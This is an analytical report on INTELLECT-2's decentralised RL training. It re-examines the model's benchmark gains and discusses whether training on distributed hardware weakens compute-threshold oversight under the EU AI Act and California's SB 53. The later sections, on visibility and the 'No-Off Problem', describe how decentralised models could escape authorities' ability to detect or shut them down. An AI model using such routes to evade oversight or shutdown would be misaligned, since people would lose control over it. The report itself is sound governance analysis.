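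The re-test also has gaps. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 30 runs on tests as small as AIME, but did only ten to save computing time. They say they used the best sampling settings for each model, but their list of settings omits both INTELLECT-2 and QwQ-32B. They also don't say whether they gave INTELLECT-2 the length instruction that accompanied every problem in its training. If they didn't, the re-test may have understated its ability.

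Test conditions clearly matter here, because QwQ-32B's score varies between reports by more than INTELLECT-2's claimed gain. On AIME 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured QwQ-32B at 69.0, while INTELLECT-2's developers measured it at 64.8. On AIME 2024, a comparison table in *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning with tools, gives QwQ-32B 79.5, higher than the developers' own score for INTELLECT-2. The re-test is more informative than the developers' table because it includes repeated runs and reports their spread. It can't exclude an improvement of a point or so in mathematics, and it has no coding test, so the 1.7-point gain on LiveCodeBench remains unchecked.

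### Why the gain was so small

Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear whether decentralisation or a general weakness of RL explains the flat result. The distributed set-up could have harmed the model through outdated answers or false scores from contributors, and the developers tested the effect of delay only on a much smaller model. But ordinary centralised RL also often brings little improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested several models trained by RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and four of them, the three Open-RS models and STILL-3, showed no significant improvement on any of the six tests. Decentralisation is therefore not needed to explain INTELLECT-2's result.

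The recipe is a more likely cause. The problems were filtered for a weaker model, the runs were short, and the length reward may have worked against accuracy. Neither of the two L1 models, which were trained with a similar length reward, significantly outperformed its starting model in the re-test. One fell from 28.7 to 24.4 on AIME 2024, although a drop of that size could be noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues had expected this, because L1 prioritizes shorter answers over accuracy. Better recipes did improve the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model; Nemotron-RR, for example, reached 48.3.

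The choice of QwQ-32B probably mattered too. RL can raise scores greatly when it starts from a model that has only been pretrained. In the same re-test, DAPO, another RL project, raised Qwen2.5-32B from 8.0 to 43.0 on AIME 2024. QwQ-32B already had most of that improvement before INTELLECT-2's training began. Further improvement was still possible for a model of its size, but INTELLECT-2's recipe did not achieve this. The table in *AgentMath* gives 85.3 on AIME 2024 for AM-Thinking-v1, which other developers built from the same pretrained Qwen2.5-32B.

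Qwen3-32B, the alternative that the developers mention, came out at the end of April 2025, just as INTELLECT-2's training finished. *AgentMath* lists it at 81.4 on AIME 2024 against QwQ-32B's 79.5, a gap of less than one question. Its advantage is clearer before reasoning training. In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the pretrained Qwen3-32B scores 65.5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 72.1 on EvalPlus, a coding test. The pretrained model behind QwQ-32B scores 55.1 and 66.3. Qwen3 also came with a thinking budget that users can set, which INTELLECT-2 was trained to follow but didn't learn. But the Qwen team had also used RL on mathematics and code for Qwen3, so further RL might have been unstable in the same way.

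Three further runs would separate these causes, each changing one thing about INTELLECT-2's training and keeping the number of updates the same:

- To test the distributed set-up, train QwQ-32B with the same recipe inside one cluster, with no delay.
- To test the recipe, keep the distributed set-up and QwQ-32B, but drop the length reward and filter the problems with QwQ-32B itself.
- To test the base model, keep everything else and start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, then compare its gain with QwQ-32B's.

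Testing each model 30 times would shrink the margin of error on AIME 2024 to about 1.5 points, and larger tests would narrow it further. The single-cluster run matters most for Prime Intellect's case, because only that run would show what the model gained or lost by training on other people's machines, but nobody has published one. Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, scored 90.8 on AIME 2024, as Senghaas and colleagues report, but it can't replace that comparison because it started from a different base model, GLM-4.5 Air.

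## Whether such training weakens oversight based on computing power

Most of the computing for INTELLECT-2 ran on outsiders' machines. This worries some people who work on AI regulation, even if the model improved little, because many rules and proposals assume that powerful models come from a few companies with enormous data centres. Training on scattered hardware could make that assumption unreliable.

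### Why regulators track computing power

Regulators who want to focus on the most dangerous models can't test a model's abilities before it exists. Computing power is easier to work with because developers can estimate it before training from the model's size and the amount of training data. The European Commission follows this reasoning in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), where it also calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

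Large amounts of computing are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. According to the Transformer article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, experts expect the largest training runs to need five gigawatts by 2030, enough to power New York City.

Distributing the hardware affects enforcement more than it affects the legal thresholds. The thresholds apply to the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), wherever they take place, so moving the work to other people's machines doesn't lower the total. But developers calculate and report their own totals, so an authority needs another way to notice those who don't report, and large data centres provide one.

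### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Commission can also impose these duties on a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them with fines from August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

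A lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, helps to identify general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open-source models need not supply the documentation unless the model is in the high-impact class.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. This includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or RL, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that most of the law's requirements apply only to companies that had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before. A start-up below that revenue level could therefore train a model above the compute threshold and avoid most of the requirements,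 whether it used a single data centre or home computers spread across many locations.

Neither set of rules depends on who owns the machines. SB 53 covers whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a model, as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The European Commission says that when a collaboration has a model developed and releases it, the coordinator is usually the responsible provider. Under either wording, Prime Intellect, rather than the people who lent it hardware, would probably be responsible for INTELLECT-2.

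### How the EU treats modified models

INTELLECT-2 was made by modifying another developer's model, so the rules on modification matter more here than the main thresholds. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the company can't find or estimate that figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one in the high-impact class. A company that exceeds the threshold need only document the modification, unless the original model was in the high-impact class, in which case all the duties apply.

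The guidelines also specify which operations to count, which is important for RL because generation uses so much of the computing. To decide whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must include the computing used to generate non-public training data, even data that is later discarded. For an ordinary model, however, "training compute" covers only operations that contribute directly to updating the weights. On a plain reading, the one-third test for a model like INTELLECT-2 would leave out generation, the part that outsiders did. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

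### The case that pooled hardware changes who can train

Clark, also a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote during the run that much AI policy assumes that only a few organisations can assemble enough computing power to train powerful systems. If models like INTELLECT-2 proved good and commercially valuable, he expected "loose federations" of organisations to pool their machines and become a new kind of developer. He also correctly predicted a distributed run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, when Epoch AI reported that a 72-billion-parameter run was under way.

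Kryś and colleagues are more concerned with what happens once such groups exist. They expect advanced capabilities to spread to more people, and they consider post-training, the stage that includes RL, especially suited to scattered machines. They also worry about losing the ability to switch a model off. Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove that ability entirely, because running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips, most of which are in data centres that an authority can reach. A network of equal peers that both trained and ran a model would have no such point of control. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also warns that distributed training could weaken rules that rely on detecting large clusters, and recommends remedies including chip registries and whistleblower programmes.

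Kryś and colleagues conclude that computing power still matters. New methods change how developers can combine chips, but developers still need as many of them. The largest cloud companies can adopt any method that works, so Kryś and colleagues expect them to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

### The case that ownership is still concentrated

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing, told Transformer that such fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already collect data on how their customers use rented machines. Secret data centres would be difficult to build, since each would still be large and they would need conspicuous fibre-optic links.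 Frontier models also need more and more computing power, which makes it harder to assemble enough unnoticed.

This argument mainly concerns big companies that split training between their own data centres. Volunteers would also have to gather a vast number of machines, so the point about chip ownership applies to them, but the point about fibre does not, at least for RL, since INTELLECT-2's workers received their weights over the internet. The same article warns that RL needs less communication between chips and might remove some of the features that make training easy to monitor. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned in it that RL was not yet well understood.

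### How much computing INTELLECT-2 used

Jaghouar and colleagues don't give a total, but their other figures allow an estimate. Two weeks at 21 minutes a step leave time for 960 steps, each with 4,096 answers. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the longest target in the main run, the trainer processed about 39 billion tokens. The standard formula, which the Commission also uses, multiplies the tokens by the number of parameters and by six:

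$$C_{\text{update}} \approx 6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (39 \times 10^{9}) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Generation took up to 4.5 times as much, which brings the total to about 4 × 10²² FLOP. This is probably too high, because it assumes that the trainer never waited, and the ratio of 4.5 may overstate the work of generation. If each step took 29 minutes, the time the workers needed to fill a batch of long answers, the total would fall to 3 × 10²² FLOP, though longer answers would raise it.

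As a rough check, the reported cost of $100,000 would rent an H100 for 50,000 hours at $2 an hour. At constant peak speed, the chip would perform 1.8 × 10²³ operations in that time, but real workloads reach only a fraction of the peak.

Training the base model took far more computing power. The Qwen team pretrained Qwen 2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter version.

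| Quantity | FLOP |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, weight updates only | 7.5 × 10²¹ |
| INTELLECT-2, including generation | 4 × 10²² |
| One-third test for modifying its base model | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Pretraining of the base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ |
| California threshold | 10²⁶ |

Prime Intellect's training therefore added about 1% to the computing already used to make the model, or 0.2% counting only updates. Even with its pretraining included, INTELLECT-2 reaches just over a third of the EU threshold and less than 4% of California's. It would also have stayed below both thresholds if Prime Intellect had trained it in a single data centre.

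### How fast decentralised training could grow

A small run in 2025 would matter more if much larger ones were about to follow. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised pretraining runs up to December 2025 had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing used for frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computing used in decentralised runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would take five and a half years to catch up, which would not be before 2031.

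Sevilla doubts that this growth can last, because somebody has to supply the machines. The largest volunteer computing project, the protein-simulation network Folding@home, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network as well funded as Bitcoin, whose equipment he values at $30 billion, could perform about 3 × 10²⁷. He considers low bandwidth a smaller obstacle, though it wastes computation. Extrapolating from small experiments, he suggests that training across 10,000 sites might take six times as much computation as central training for the same result.

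Decentralised training is much closer to the legal thresholds than to the frontier, and the thresholds stay fixed until amended. If decentralised runs start from 6 × 10²³ FLOP and grow 20-fold a year, they would pass the EU threshold in about a year and California's in less than two. A network the size of Folding@home would exceed the EU threshold but not California's. Sevilla's forecast is therefore more reassuring about who will build the most powerful models than about whether decentralised developers will ever train models that the law covers.

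In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), Alexander Long expects far more growth. He works at Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, so he has a stake in the answer. He argues that volunteers will never supply enough machines, but that people would if they received part-ownership of the model in return. His evidence is Bitcoin, which drew about 17 gigawatts in 2022. The 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts.

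Long and Sevilla both use Bitcoin as an example but reach very different figures, because Long compares electricity and Sevilla compares money. Sevilla's comparison is more useful here because Bitcoin equipment can't train language models. Contributors would have to buy AI chips, which cost far more per watt. Sevilla estimates that Bitcoin's $30 billion would pay for one gigawatt-scale AI site rather than 17 gigawatts of such sites.

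Recent runs don't show steady growth either. *Agora* (2026), a paper from Long's company, describes how 330 contributed machines pretrained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The training took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than half of what INTELLECT-1 took in 2024. The achievement was doing this on machines that mostly had consumer graphics cards.

### What follows if only the last stage is decentralised

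INTELLECT-2 was built on QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained, and that earlier training accounts for about 99% of the total computing. Regulators who wanted to control such models could therefore focus on the companies that do the pretraining. The EU's rules apply to any developer that releases a model in the Union, wherever it is based. But this approach works only before the weights are public. After Alibaba released QwQ-32B, it could not practically control who trained it further.

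The share of compute used in the last stage of training is also a poor guide to how much that stage changes a model, because RL can greatly improve a model that has only been pretrained. The one-third test would not cover a modification that uses little compute but has large effects. The Commission's power to single out a model for its capabilities suits that case better than any compute threshold.

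This weakness has little to do with decentralisation. Running at 30% of their peak speed, 512 modern data-centre chips could do all of INTELLECT-2's computing in about three days. Anyone with roughly $100,000 could rent them, and the resulting model would fall just as far below the thresholds.

Decentralised RL would also run short of good starting models if companies stopped publishing their weights, a possibility that Kryś and colleagues raise. Decentralised pretraining could fill the gap, so *Covenant-72B* matters more here than INTELLECT-2. Its developers pretrained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with participation open to anyone, and report that it used more computing power than any earlier run on globally distributed hardware. They call it "broadly competitive" with centrally trained models of similar size, but the comparison models include LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released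 in 2023, so the result doesn't show that decentralised pretraining is near the frontier.

### Visibility and the off switch

INTELLECT-2 is weak evidence that decentralised training is hard to detect. Prime Intellect announced the run in advance and showed its progress on a public dashboard. It also controlled the run, so an authority that wanted to stop it would have had one company to contact. Projects open to strangers are also hard to keep secret, because potential contributors have to be able to find them. The contributors to INTELLECT-2 were harder to identify, since many used pseudonyms, but current law doesn't place duties on them.

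Long's proposal differs from INTELLECT-2 on these points. The contributors would own the model jointly, and each would hold only a piece of it, so nobody could copy the whole. He argues that this would be safer than the present system. The training data and methods would be public, making hidden flaws easier to find. Companies and countries would have less reason to race, because they could share the largest models. And nobody could remove a model's safeguards alone, because any change would need the other owners' agreement.

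Long also describes the "No-Off Problem", which he calls the core risk of his approach. A model spread over many machines keeps running as long as enough of them stay online, and owners who earn money from it have a reason not to disconnect. Better checks on contributors' work would make the problem worse in one respect, because they would also stop outsiders from disrupting a dangerous run.

INTELLECT-2 did not have Long's safeguards, but the problem he describes did not arise during its training. After the release, anyone could copy the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall it, but this is true of every open-weight model, however it was trained. Pluralis-8B is closer to Long's design because each participant held only one part of the model, and *Agora* reports that no single party ever had all the weights. Long's full definition also rules out a group of participants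 combining their parts.

### What developers chose next

Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster for INTELLECT-3, a 106-billion-parameter model released in November 2025. Senghaas and colleagues report that they trained it for two months, including experiments, on 512 H200s (Nvidia data-centre chips) joined by very fast links. If the chips averaged 30% of their peak speed, the training used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 20 times as much as INTELLECT-2. The company kept asynchronous RL, which it calls the only practical way to train efficiently on long tasks, but no longer relied on volunteers' machines.

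This is only one company's decision, and Senghaas and colleagues don't explain it. But Prime Intellect had more experience with decentralised RL than almost anyone, and it preferred a cluster once it could get one. The choice fits Sevilla's view that companies able to afford data centres will use them and leave internet training to smaller projects. It also weakens the idea that RL's modest need for communication will by itself draw developers to scattered hardware.

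Lower costs might still attract them. *ECHO-2* (2026) describes a system organised much like INTELLECT-2's. In tests on models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, it reports large savings, with rewards comparable to those of strong alternatives. *AuroraRL* (2026) also presents its system for RL over decentralised networks as cost-efficient. If the savings hold up in larger runs, the main users may be established companies that rent cheap machines from many suppliers. Regulators would find such companies much easier to deal with than Clark's loose federations, because a known developer would still be responsible for the model.
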